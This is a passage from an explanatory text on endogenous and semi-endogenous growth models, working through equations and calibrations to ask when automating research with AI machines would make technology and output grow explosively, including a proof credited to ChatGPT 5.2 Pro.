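where A now also starts at 1, saving initially adds 7% a year to the capital stock, and wear removes 5%. These equations reach infinity after about 58 years. Logarithmic returns, which prevent a finite-time explosion when machines do only the research, fail to prevent one when machines do everything. Young's log of a log is still steep enough. Technology then grows double-exponentially and output faster still, but both are finite at every date.

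### A ceiling that rises with technology

Trammell and Korinek raise a further possibility, which is that better technology lifts the ceiling. Research by people divides among separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas an AI system can use additional hardware to become larger instead of more numerous. They note that AI development has already benefited from chips that do more calculations in parallel and pass the results along with less delay. If such improvements continue, the penalty for doing more research at once may fall over time. They write this as

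g_A = h(A) · f(K),

where f has a ceiling as before and h describes how the level of technology changes the pace of research.

Once machines are plentiful, f is close to its ceiling, and adding more machines makes little difference. If the ceiling is 4% and h starts at 1, growth is then 4% · h(A), so its path depends on the shape of h. The test for an explosion is the same integral with h in place of f: ∫ dx / h(e^x).

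If h levels off at 2, growth settles at 8%. If h is 1 + ln A, technology grows double-exponentially. If h is any positive power of A, growth is hyperbolic, even though there is a ceiling on what extra research can achieve at any given moment. Technology in the model reaches infinity in 25 years if each doubling of technology doubles the ceiling, and in 250 years if each doubling raises the ceiling by only 7%. In the slower case, growth reaches 30% only after technology has improved more than 500-million-fold.

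The function h can also fall. If ideas get harder to find, the ceiling falls as technology advances, and growth could decline however many machines do research. The outcome depends on whether technology shortens each research step faster than it increases the number of steps needed for a further improvement. Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about the shape of h today.

The answer may differ between fields. Better hardware can cut a software test from an hour to a minute, but it doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, unless researchers find a reliable way to predict the result. If economy-wide progress depends on trials like that, the ceiling could stay close to its present level even as AI software improves quickly.

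## Romer's model when machines do the research

In Romer's model, ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), so a given research effort always yields the same percentage growth. With room for crowding, the equation is

g_A = δ · R^λ.

Romer assumed that only knowledge and skilled people produce new designs. He left machines out of research largely to simplify the analysis, and presumed that including them would not change the basic dynamics as long as research relied more on skill than other work did. But if β stays at zero, even a small role for machines changes the dynamics completely, because the number of machines grows with output while the number of skilled people does not.

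### The date of the explosion

Suppose machines take over research, a constant share of the capital stock does it, and the ratio of capital to output stays fixed. With a constant population, research then rises in proportion to technology. If A starts at 1,

g_A = g0 · A^λ,

where g0 is the growth rate when the machines take over. This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = λ, so technology reaches infinity after

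t = 1 / (λ · g0).

If growth starts at 2% a year, it explodes after 50 years if λ = 1, 100 years if λ = 0.5 and 500 years if λ = 0.1. Population growth of 1% a year would shorten each of these times by about a fifth, because more workers produce more output and therefore more machines.

### Letting capital accumulate

These dates ignore the time it takes to build machines out of savings. Take the economy that saves 21% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and starts with capital worth three years' output. With K also starting at 1, its two equations are

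g_A = 2% · K^λ and g_K = 7% · (A/K)^(2/3) − 5%.

The 7% is the saving rate divided by three years, and (A/K)^(2/3) is output per unit of capital relative to its starting level. At first both growth rates are 2%.

To look for an explosion, suppose that one comes at a date T, and that close to it K behaves like (T − t)^(−p) and A like (T − t)^(−q), where T − t is the time remaining. The growth rate of (T − t)^(−p) is p/(T − t), so the first equation requires

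q / (T − t) ∝ (T − t)^(−λp).

The powers of (T − t) match only if λp = 1. In the second equation the 5% for wear is a constant, which becomes negligible as capital growth rises without limit. That leaves

p / (T − t) ∝ (T − t)^(−(2/3)·(q − p)),

which requires (2/3)·(q − p) = 1. The solution is p = 1/λ and q = 1/λ + 3/2. Both are positive for any positive λ, so an explosive path exists.

Close to the explosion, the growth rate of technology rises with A^(1/q). When λ = 1, this is A^0.4, compared with A itself if the ratio of capital to output were fixed. Slow saving therefore weakens the feedback from technology to its own growth, but the feedback remains positive. Solving the equations numerically gives the length of the delay.

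| λ | Infinity with a fixed capital–output ratio | Infinity with capital built from savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 50 | Year 73 |
| 0.5 | Year 100 | Year 127 |
| 0.1 | Year 500 | Year 535 |

At λ = 1, technology is growing at only about 8% in year 50, by which time the simpler equation has reached infinity. Capital is then worth about two years of output, down from three at the start. Output growth passes 30% in year 67, when output is about 60 times its starting level, compared with year 47 and about 15 times in the simpler equation.

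Matching powers gives one explosive path but does not prove that the economy ends up on it. Aghion and colleagues give a short argument for a simpler economy, in which goods production uses no capital and nothing wears out. With λ = 1 and suitable units, its equations are g_A = K and g_K = A/K. The two growth rates cannot stay equal, because A/K would then be constant, so capital would grow at a constant rate while the growth rate of technology kept rising. Technology must therefore eventually grow faster than capital. Multiplying the two equations gives g_A · g_K = A, so once g_A is the larger factor, it exceeds the square root of A. This is enough for a finite-time explosion, with ε at least 0.5.

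### Partial automation

Machines do not have to replace people entirely. Let research combine the two as

R = K^ξ · S^(1−ξ),

where S is the number of human researchers and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of machines. Aghion and colleagues interpret ξ as the fraction of research tasks that machines do. The elasticity of substitution is exactly one, the borderline between gross complements and gross substitutes. Research stops without people, but additional machines always increase it.

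If S is constant, growth is proportional to K^(ξλ), so ξλ replaces λ in every formula above. Any positive ξ is then enough for an explosion in Romer's model. With λ = 1 and a machine weight of ξ = 0.1, the economy reaches infinity after 500 years, or 535 if capital has to accumulate. With ξ = 0.5, it takes 100 years, or 127 with capital accumulation.

Suppose technology doubles and the capital stock eventually doubles with it. At ξ = 0.1 and λ = 1, this raises research, and hence the growth rate, by 7%. If ideas got harder to find, the doubling would also make research less productive, and automation would have to pass a threshold before the gain outweighed the loss. At β = 0 research doesn't become less productive, so the 7% gain is enough to keep growth accelerating.

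Aghion and colleagues published a proof for partial automation that contained a mistake, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a shorter proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. This proof rescales capital and technology so that the two equations combine into a single lower bound on the speed of progress. Its algebra assumes that β is positive, but the proof also works at β = 0 if the logarithm of A replaces the rescaled technology level. The bound then implies that growth rises with a positive power of A for every positive ξ.

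If people and machines were instead gross complements, the fixed number of people would limit research. Aghion and colleagues show that a single step of automation would then raise the growth rate in Romer's model only once.

These equations all assume that someone keeps paying for the research. In Romer's model, patents last forever and new products never make old ones obsolete. Trammell and Korinek describe other fully endogenous models in which each innovation displaces the last, so as innovation accelerated, the time each inventor has to earn a profit would shrink towards zero. Firms would stop investing before that happened. In such models, automation may fail to raise growth even where an explosion is technologically possible.

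### The razor's edge

Constant growth with a constant research force requires β to be exactly zero. If β is slightly positive, growth fades, and if it is slightly negative, growth explodes even without machines. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones calls the objection to such assumptions the "linearity critique" and traces it to the 1960s. Robert Solow made a similar complaint in 1994 about an earlier group of models that needed exactly constant returns to capital. He wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) quote this passage in *Endogenous Growth* and try to answer it.

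A small error in β takes a long time to matter when people do the research. The table shows the growth rate after a century if growth starts at 2% and the number of human researchers stays constant, and the date of the explosion if machines do the research and the capital–output ratio is fixed.

| β | Growth in year 100, people | Technology level in year 100, people | Infinity, machines, λ = 1 | Infinity, machines, λ = 0.1 |
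|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.5% | 9.3 | Year 45 | Year 250 |
| −0.01 | 2.04% | 7.5 | Year 49 | Year 455 |
| 0 | 2% | 7.4 | Year 50 | Year 500 |
| 0.01 | 1.96% | 7.2 | Year 51 | Year 556 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 6.2 | Year 56 | Never |

With human researchers, a β of −0.1 leads to infinity only in year 500, and a β of −0.01 only in year 5,000. This supports one of Romer's own defences of his model, which was meant to explain how other variables influence growth. He argued that assumptions about technology levels far above today's have little effect on that explanation. The defence is weaker when machines do the research, because technology then reaches such levels within decades.

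But an explosion driven by machines does not require β to be exactly zero. At λ = 1, an error of 0.1 in β in either direction moves the date of the explosion by only about five years. At λ = 0.1, the same error can eliminate the explosion because the feedback is already weak. The linearity critique is therefore a strong objection to Romer's account of steady growth but, unless λ is small, a much weaker one to the prediction that automated research would make growth explode.

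Dalgaard and Kreiner reply that steady growth requires only that, with a constant research force, the growth rate settles at some positive number when the stock of knowledge is very large. The relationship need not be exactly proportional at every level of technology, and returns to knowledge may rise, fall or alternate for centuries. They ask why a new piece of information should be completely useless for producing further ideas just because many others already exist.

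Their example treats knowledge and research labour as gross substitutes in the production of ideas. One version, with an elasticity of two and both R and A starting at 1, is

g_A = (0.1 + 0.041 · √(R/A))².

Growth starts at 2%. With a constant number of researchers, R/A shrinks as knowledge accumulates, and growth declines towards 1% but never below it. This result requires an elasticity above one, though no exponent needs a special value. Dalgaard and Kreiner concede that nobody knows whether the elasticity is that high.

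In the same equation, if machines do the research and R rises in proportion to A, R/A stays at 1 and growth stays at 2% forever. The example sustains growth forever by letting knowledge replace researchers, so additional researchers matter less as knowledge accumulates. That also removes the feedback that would make machine research explosive. A different function could satisfy Dalgaard and Kreiner's condition and still produce explosive growth. For example, if growth were R^λ multiplied by a term that levels off at a positive number as A rises, the model would eventually behave like Romer's.

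Another reply is that every model of steady exponential growth contains an exactly linear equation somewhere. In semi-endogenous models it is the population equation, in which births are proportional to the number of people. Defenders of those models answer that this assumption is easier to justify, because people have children at some rate per person, but there is no comparable reason for ideas to produce ideas in exact proportion. Trammell (2025), in a comment on *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, credits two models by Pietro Peretto and a co-author with avoiding the linearity critique while keeping growth fully endogenous. However, he thinks they worsen another implausible implication, that economies would gain enormously from having fewer products.

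### The objection from history

If more research produces faster growth without limit, growth should have accelerated long before anyone thought of automating research. For most of history, better technology supported a larger population, so people had the same role as machines in the equations above. Trammell and Korinek point out that replacing capital with labour in their model of full automation gives Kremer's account of the distant past, when population growth did accelerate roughly hyperbolically.

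Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Jones describes, combines this loop with β = 0. Technology growth is proportional to the logarithm of population, and population grows whenever income exceeds subsistence. This produces double-exponential growth, which resembles the long record of near-stagnation followed by a rapid rise. The logarithm's diminishing returns are steep enough to prevent a finite-time explosion, but replacing it with any positive power of population would bring the explosion back. Jones notes that the model fails for the past century, when population growth slowed.

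Slower population growth does not reconcile Romer's equation with the data, because the number of researchers kept rising. Romer remarked that both the stock of human capital and the share of it in research were higher than ever. Even with λ = 0.5, the fivefold increase that Jones recorded in American research should have raised growth from 2% to 4.5%. With λ = 0.1, growth should have reached only 2.3%, an increase that would be hard to detect.

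This changes the explosion dates. Within Jones's confidence interval, growth at most roughly doubled. If β = 0 and a fivefold increase in research doubled growth, λ would be 0.43, and automated research would lead to infinity after 116 years with a fixed capital–output ratio, or about 145 years with capital accumulation. If growth did not rise at all, λ would be zero and there would be no explosion. The 50-year date therefore comes from a version of the model that is inconsistent with twentieth-century growth, unless something else held growth back.

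Research has also always used some capital, such as microscopes and wind tunnels. At β = 0, any weight on capital makes growth accelerate even with a constant number of researchers. With λ = 1, growth of 1.8% in 1880 and a capital weight of 0.3, growth would have averaged 3.2% a year from 1929 to 1987, compared with the 1.75% that Jones measured. A weight of 0.1 would have given 2.1%, close enough to the measured figure for ordinary fluctuations to hide the difference.

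### Two ways to change the model

To explain why much more research had produced roughly the same growth, Jones made β positive. In his model, the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, and a research subsidy can raise growth only temporarily. Dalgaard and Kreiner point out that this is a bleak prospect when fertility is falling. In the United Nations projections they cite, the G7 countries, which do much of the world's research, would have about as many people in 2050 as in 1998. If ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of researchers stops growing, exponential growth in living standards eventually ends.

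According to Jones, several economists therefore looked for a way to remove the scale effect while keeping the influence of policy on long-run growth. They kept β = 0 for each product and changed what the additional researchers do. Young argued that when innovation becomes more profitable, the result may be a greater variety of solutions to similar problems instead of faster improvement of each one. He took this idea from S. C. Gilfillan, who wrote about invention in the 1930s.

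## When ideas get harder to find: the threshold for an explosion

In Jones's semi-endogenous model, β is positive. If a constant share of the population does research, the research input rises in proportion to the population L, and

g_A = δ · A^(−β) · L^λ.

Suppose technology grows so fast that A^β rises faster than L^λ. Research then gets harder more quickly than new researchers can make up for, and growth slows. If technology grows slowly, the opposite happens and growth picks up. The economy settles where the two rise at the same rate, so that β · g_A = λ · g_L, or

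g_A = g_L · λ/β,

where g_L is the growth rate of the population.

Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimate that λ/β is about 1/3 for the American economy, a figure that is widely used. With population growth of 1% a year, technology would then grow by about a third of a percent a year in the long run. For technology to grow by 2% a year, research would have to grow by 6% a year, which can last only while the share of people who work as researchers keeps rising.

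If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows but never ends. With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth falls from 2% to 0.5% after 50 years and 0.3% after a century.

### When machines do the research

Now let capital become a gross substitute for labour in research, while the production of goods still needs people. Research then rises roughly in proportion to output, A · L, and the equation becomes

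g_A ∝ A^(−β) · (A·L)^λ = A^(λ−β) · L^λ.

Doubling the technology level allows twice as many machine researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates even with a constant population. Technology then follows the hyperbolic equation with ε = λ − β and reaches infinity in finite time. If λ equals β, a constant population gives constant growth.

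If λ is smaller than β, long-run growth still depends on the population. Growth is constant when (β − λ) · g_A = λ · g_L, which gives

g_A = g_L · λ/(β − λ).

The table shows long-run technology growth when the population grows by 1% a year.

| λ/β | People do the research | Machines do the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 9/10 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | Double-exponential growth |
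| 2 | 2% | Infinite in finite time |

Trammell and Korinek calculate that at λ/β = 1/3, automating research raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. The gain is modest, and growth would still fade if the population were constant. Closer to the threshold, small differences in λ/β have a large effect on growth.

The second example in Aghion and colleagues is the case λ = 1, where an explosion requires β < 1. Their argument for Romer's model also works here. In suitable units, and ignoring depreciation, it shows that the growth rate of technology eventually exceeds A^((1−β)/2), which is enough for a finite-time explosion.

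Whether growth explodes thus depends only on the ratio λ/β, which can also be estimated from long records of steady growth. The timing depends on the individual values of λ and β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, growth that starts at 2% a year reaches infinity after 100 years. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the ratio is the same but the explosion takes 1,000 years.

### A boom below the threshold

Even if λ is below β, the switch to machines could start a long boom. Suppose the population is constant, λ = 1 and β = 3, and automation suddenly multiplies research a hundredfold. Technology growth jumps from 2% to 200% a year. If research then rises with output, by the end of the first year the technology level has more than doubled and its growth has dropped to 40%. After five years growth is below 10%. After 25 years it is back to 2%, and technology is ten times its starting level.

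With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the same hundredfold increase also produces a tenfold gain by the time growth has returned to 2%, but this takes 92 years, compared with 115 years at a steady 2%. The ratio determines the size of the gain, but a low λ can spread it over so many years that few people would notice.

Trammell and Korinek think a large increase in research is possible because information-processing equipment still accounts for less than 2% of American output. Firms could buy much more of it before a shortage of people to build chips limited them. They add that faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do other kinds of work. A boom that would have been temporary if only research were automated could then become permanent.

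### Automating part of production too

To include that possibility, let capital do some of the work in both sectors. With a constant population, the equations are

Y ∝ A · K^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β) · K^ξ.

The exponent α is capital's weight in production, about 1/3 today. Let ξ now stand for capital's exponent in the research equation, the machines' weight in research multiplied by λ. The value of ξ rises from zero, when people do all the research, to λ, when machines do all of it. Economists call functions of this form, with an elasticity of substitution of one, Cobb-Douglas.

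If capital stays in proportion to output, K ∝ A · K^α. Collecting the capital terms on one side gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)).

Better technology raises output, some of the output becomes new capital, and that capital raises output again. Doubling A therefore more than doubles the capital stock, by a factor of 2.8 at α = 1/3 and 8 at α = 2/3. Putting this into the research equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β),

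so growth is hyperbolic if

ξ/(1 − α) > β.

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3, so λ/β = 1/3, and machines do all the research, so ξ = λ. After technology doubles, maintaining the growth rate takes 2³ = 8 times as much research. At α = 2/3, the capital stock also rises eightfold, which is exactly enough to supply that research, so an explosion needs α above 2/3, about twice its present value. If λ/β is 3/5, maintaining the growth rate takes only 3.2 times as much research, and an explosion needs α above 2/5.

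If machines do only part of the research, dividing the condition by β shows how automation in one sector can substitute for automation in the other:

(machines' weight in research) · λ/β > 1 − α.

The next table gives the weight in research that machines must exceed for growth to explode.

| Capital's weight in production, α | λ/β = 1/3 | λ/β = 3/5 | λ/β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Impossible | Impossible | 67% |
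| 1/2 | Impossible | 83% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 17% | 10% |

As α approaches 1, the weight required in research shrinks towards zero. If machines can do all the work in production, any positive weight in research is enough for growth to explode, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

Trammell and Korinek describe this condition as weaker than λ > β, but part of the difference comes from how A is defined. In Y = A · L, technology multiplies only labour, whereas here it multiplies the output of labour and capital together. At α = 1/3, a 1% improvement of this second kind eventually raises output by 1.5%. If α stays at 1/3 and we convert β to match, the two conditions are identical, so an explosion becomes easier only if α rises.

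The conversion also changes the thresholds in the worked examples. If the estimate of 1/3 describes technology that multiplies labour, and was measured while α was 1/3, the equivalent ratio for technology that multiplies all output is 2/9, and an explosion needs α above 7/9 instead of 2/3. Likewise, an estimate of 3/5 becomes 2/5, and an explosion needs α above 3/5.

### Proving the condition

The derivation assumes that capital keeps pace with output, but capital falls behind during an explosion. A proof has to account for how capital accumulates, and the third example in Aghion and colleagues contains an error at this step.

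They wanted to show that an explosion does not require complete automation. If α, ξ and β are all 1/2, for instance, ξ/(1 − α) is 1, twice the value of β. They tried to extend the method of their second example by multiplying the two growth rates and reducing the product to a power of A. In suitable units the product is

g_A · g_K = A^(1−β) · K^(ξ+α−1).

The hard part is comparing K with A. With β = 3, ξ = 1 and α = 0.8, the product is A^(−2) · K^0.8. Capital outgrows technology in this case, but K > A implies only that the product is larger than A^(−1.2), which shrinks as technology advances. This bound is too weak to prove an explosion. Jones has since marked the last step of the published argument as wrong in his online copy of the chapter.

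Trammell's correct proof dates from 2023. Jones suspected that a neater one existed and used the problem as a test for AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him the shorter proof on 13 December 2025.

This proof starts from the full equations, in which s is the saving rate and w the rate of wear:

dK/dt = s · A · K^α − w · K

dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · K^ξ.

Each quantity appears on the right-hand side of its own equation, which makes them hard to solve together. The proof replaces them with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β. By the chain rule,

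dk/dt = (1 − α) · (s · A − w · k)

da/dt = β · δ · K^ξ.

Apart from wear, the speed of k now depends only on technology, and the speed of a only on capital. Leave out wear for the moment, choose units that remove the constants, and write n = 1/β and m = ξ/(1 − α). Then

dk/dt = a^n and da/dt = k^m.

ChatGPT combined these by differentiating the second equation again. A shorter way to the same result is to divide one by the other, which gives k^m dk = a^n da. Integrating both sides,

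k^(m+1)/(m + 1) = a^(n+1)/(n + 1) + constant.

The constant becomes negligible as a grows, so k rises in proportion to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). This is the comparison between capital and technology that the original proof lacked. Substituting it into da/dt = k^m leaves an equation for technology alone:

da/dt ∝ a^(m(n+1)/(m+1)).

This is the hyperbolic equation again if the power is above 1. That requires m(n + 1) > m + 1, which simplifies to m · n > 1. In the original notation, the condition is ξ/(1 − α) > β.

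ChatGPT argued in a remark that depreciation cannot stop the explosion. While growth is slow, capital has time to adjust to output, so the simple derivation is roughly right and growth accelerates. Once growth is fast, depreciation becomes negligible, as in Romer's model.

The threshold is therefore the same whether or not capital keeps pace, but how quickly growth accelerates is very different. With β = 3, ξ = 1 and α = 0.8, each doubling of technology quadruples its growth rate in the simple derivation, but raises it by only 26% in the full equations close to the explosion.

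The proof also shows that the condition describes feedback between technology and capital. A 1% rise in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1 − α) percent, and a 1% rise in capital eventually raises technology by ξ/β percent. Multiplying 1/(1 − α) by ξ/β gives the loop gain, which is the size of each round of feedback relative to the one before. Growth explodes if the loop gain is above 1.

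### Would machines face the same returns?

The estimate of 1/3 for λ/β comes from research done by people. If machines do all the research but production still needs people, the ratio would have to triple before growth exploded. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the ratio might be higher for AI.

λ could rise because AI systems can become larger instead of more numerous. Trammell and Korinek compare present estimates to a forecast of the benefits of population growth that assumes everyone must live on their own farm and nobody can gather in laboratories or cities. Returns to scale might even increase, which would put λ above 1.

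β could fall if ideas are getting harder to find partly because of the limits of the human brain. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Ajay Agrawal and co-authors in which researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas. People can consider only small combinations at once, whereas a growing AI model could consider larger ones. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about the years of study that people need to reach the frontier of a field. But they note that AI would not help if the easy discoveries are simply gone.

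Another advantage of AI is that developers can run many copies of their best model, so expanding machine research need not lower the average ability of researchers. Among humans, average ability probably fell as a larger share of the population went into research, so a count of researchers exaggerates how much research effort grew. Suppose technology grew by 2% a year while measured effort grew by 6%, a ratio of 1/3. If effort adjusted for ability grew by only 3.3%, the ratio is 3/5. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu arrive at about 3/5 after such a correction. Even this higher ratio is below 1, the threshold for an explosion if only research is automated.

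The ratio is much higher in the fields that make AI cheaper. The efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which implies a ratio of about 5. For software, Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, any ratio above 1 is enough for an explosion in software alone, provided nothing else holds research back.

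Trammell and Korinek warn that the hardware figure ignores help from other industries. If better chips came partly from advances in optics or chemistry, the chip industry's own researchers achieved less than the figure suggests. But an economy-wide average hides the possibility that a few fast-improving fields could supply the researchers for all the others.

### A network of research sectors

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an innovation network in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Their model has a technological feedback loop, in which better software and chips increase the amount of work that AI can do, including research on software and chips. It also has an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes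 explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

The condition extends the one for a single research sector. To apply it, we need to know labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, with the same Cobb-Douglas form as before. A 1% increase in the number of AI workers then raises the effective workforce in each sector by f percent. The number of AI workers is the number of chips, multiplied by the efficiency of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Using the ratios above, with 1.5 for software, the extra work eventually has these effects:

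| Effect of 1% more AI workers | Resulting rise in AI workers |
|---|---|
| More goods, which pay for more chips | f% |
| Better technology for making goods, which pays for more chips | f/3% |
| More efficient chips | 5f% |
| More efficient software | 1.5f% |
| Total | 7.8f% |

The loop gain is 7.8 · f. It passes 1 when f is about 13%, and from then on each round of feedback is larger than the last.

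The full model has the same threshold as the simplified version. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would make growth explosive, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Below the threshold, growth rises ever more steeply with automation. In the simplified version, automating 4% of tasks raises long-run growth by two fifths, automating about 7% doubles it, and automating 10% quadruples it.

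These percentages are low mainly because of the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which lets abundant AI work make up for scarce human work without limit. With f = 13%, a millionfold increase in AI workers makes the effective workforce six times as large, although people still do 87% of the tasks. If the tasks were gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an infinite number of AI workers would raise the effective workforce by only 15%. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation excludes such bottlenecks, which they consider important. They show that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

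The returns to hardware research matter almost as much. They contribute 5 of the 7.8 in the simplified version. If chip research did not feed back, the threshold would rise from 13% to 35%, and without the software loop as well, it would rise to 75%. In the full calibration, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating a task in final goods production. The 13% threshold therefore depends heavily on one industry's record and on the assumption that its own researchers were responsible for it.

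Davidson and colleagues also simulate uneven automation, which may be more realistic if AI companies automate their own work first. With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, their model reaches infinity within six years. If software returns are lower than estimated, that 5% could determine whether growth explodes. With a ratio of 0.7, progress from fully automated software research alone would slow down. In the simplified version, automating 5% of tasks in the other sectors adds 0.32 to the loop gain, raising it to 1.02.

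A gain that close to 1 would take a very long time to cause an explosion. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just past the threshold may need many decades to reach infinity. The six-year figure also leaves out bottlenecks, so it describes how fast the feedback could run if no human task, experiment or chip factory slowed it down.

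## Models in which new products absorb extra researchers

Unlike Jones's model, second-wave models keep β = 0 for each product, and a larger population develops more products. Young published the first of these models in 1998, and Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and the team of Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson published others within about a year. All of these models distinguish vertical innovation, which improves an existing product or the way a firm makes it, from horizontal innovation, which adds a new product.

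### How entry holds research per product constant

Each product belongs to one firm, which can charge more than its costs because no other product is quite the same. Suppose the firm's price is a third above the cost of production. Launching a product costs 40 annual wages, and investors launch one whenever they expect a yearly profit of at least 10% of that, or 4 wages. A firm with 15 production workers earns 5 wages above its production costs. It spends one on a developer who improves the product, which leaves exactly 4, so nobody gains by launching another product.

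Now suppose the population doubles. At first each firm sells twice as much. It has 30 production workers and earns 10 wages above its production costs, so it can hire a second developer and still make a profit of 8 wages, twice what investors require. New firms therefore enter and take customers from existing ones until sales per product fall back to their old level. The economy then has twice as many products, and each again has 15 production workers and one developer.

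If R is the research that goes into improving products and M is the number of products, the average quality Q of a product grows at

g_Q = δ · (R/M)^λ.

This is Romer's equation with research per product in place of total research. A larger population raises g_Q only while new firms are still entering. After that, R and M have risen in the same proportion, and g_Q is back at its earlier level. Peretto (1998), in *Technological Change and Population Growth*, finds that changes in population size have only temporary effects. Howitt (1999), in *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing*, describes the same mechanism in terms of demand. New products split up the growing demand, so the reward for any one innovation does not rise with population. A research subsidy still raises growth in his model, because it changes how much research firms do on each product.

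### What variety adds to growth

People also benefit from the extra products. How much depends on θ, the elasticity of substitution between products. Suppose M products of quality Q share L_P production workers equally, and each worker makes one unit. Each product then contributes Q · L_P/M. The standard formula raises each contribution to the power (θ−1)/θ, adds them up and raises the sum to the power θ/(θ−1). Total consumption is

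C = [M · (Q · L_P/M)^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1)) = M^(1/(θ−1)) · Q · L_P.

If a constant share of the population L works in production, consumption per person is proportional to M^(1/(θ−1)) · Q. This product is the technology level A of the earlier sections. When the population grows at a rate n, M grows at n too, so consumption per person grows at

g = n/(θ−1) + g_Q.

At θ = 4, doubling the number of products benefits consumers as much as having 26% more of every existing product. An economy with twice as many people is therefore 26% richer per person but grows no faster. With population growth of 1% a year, increasing variety adds a third of a percentage point to growth. If products were closer substitutes, with θ = 11, it would add only a tenth of a point.

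### When improvements to a product run out

The second-wave models work only if a constant number of developers per product produces constant improvement. Bloom and co-authors found that in several industries each further improvement took more research than the last. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept this finding and still obtain growth that policy can change. They assume that the possibilities for improving any one product run out, but new products create more. In their example, film cameras developed from simple boxes into elaborate single-lens reflex systems, and when little remained to improve, digital cameras brought sensors and image software that could be improved in turn.

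In the model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, existing firms improve their products and new firms invent new ones. Each year a firm has about a one-in-five chance of running out of improvements. Its product's quality then stays the same while the average rises, and the firm leaves the market once that quality falls to 87% of the average. New products also start at 87% of the average but can still improve. With the values they choose to match American data, a typical product improves by 4.4% a year for a little over four years and then stays on the market for about seven more. At any moment about 40% of products are improving.

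The next table breaks down the growth of consumption per person in this calibration, in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | Population growing by 1% a year | Constant population |
|---|---|---|
| Greater variety | 0.33 | 0 |
| Improvement of existing products | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| New products starting below average quality | −0.11 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.78 |

Quality, the sum of the second and third rows, contributes 1.67 of the 2.00 percentage points. If the population stops growing, the economy loses the gain from variety, but fewer new products dilute its average quality, so growth falls only to 1.78%. In Jones's semi-endogenous model, growth would fall towards zero.

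The split is partly an assumption. Variety's contribution of 0.33 percentage points is n/(θ−1) with θ = 4, and it would be a full point with θ = 2. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues set the difficulty of improving products so that total growth comes to 2%. They present the calibration as an illustration, but it roughly agrees with separate work by Daniel Garcia-Macia and co-authors, who attribute about three quarters of American productivity growth between 2003 and 2013 to firms improving their own products. The model's figure is higher, at 89%, partly because it makes every new product start so far below average.

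Growth in the model also relies on new products starting at a fixed fraction of current average quality. If they started at a fixed absolute quality, the economy would lose each firm's improvements when the firm closed, and growth would again depend on population. Newer American factories tend to be more productive when they open than older ones were when they opened, which supports the assumption but doesn't show that the fraction is constant.

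### What AI researchers would do in such a market

AI could help launch products, improve them or both. In the calibrated model the rate at which a firm improves its product is proportional to

(cost of launching a product) / (cost of improving one).

The launch cost appears here because firms enter until a new firm is worth what it cost to launch. When launching is expensive, there are fewer firms, each is more valuable, and each gains more from a better product.

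If AI makes both activities ten times cheaper, the ratio stays the same. Ten times as many products come onto the market, each improving as fast as before. Consumption per person rises to 2.2 times its old level, and growth then continues at 2%. If AI halves only the cost of improvement, the rate of improvement doubles to 8.8% and total growth rises to about 6.4%, assuming the model's maximum rate of improvement is higher than 8.8%. If AI instead makes launching 10% cheaper and leaves the cost of improvement unchanged, long-run growth falls by more than 0.4 percentage points, because additional competitors reduce the profit each firm could earn from a better product.

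Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that AI may make it easier to reverse-engineer a rival's product, and that firms might then invent new product lines to escape imitators. They conjecture that research labour could end up almost entirely in product innovation.

These are one-off changes in cost. If machines do the research, their number also grows with output, so the long-run result depends on whether the number of products grows as fast as the number of machines. Suppose the population is constant, goods production still needs people, and a research machine always costs the same amount of goods. Wages then rise in proportion to A. If the launch cost has the same Cobb-Douglas form as before, and η is the share of it that pays for human work, the cost of launching a product rises in proportion to A^η.

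Firms enter until sales per product are in proportion to that cost, so sales per product also rise with A^η. If firms spend a constant share of their sales on machines that improve the product, research per product rises with A^η as well, and

g_Q ∝ A^(ηλ).

Total sales rise with A, so the number of products rises with A^(1−η). Adding the gain from variety at θ = 4 gives

g_A = g_Q + (1−η)/3 · g_A.

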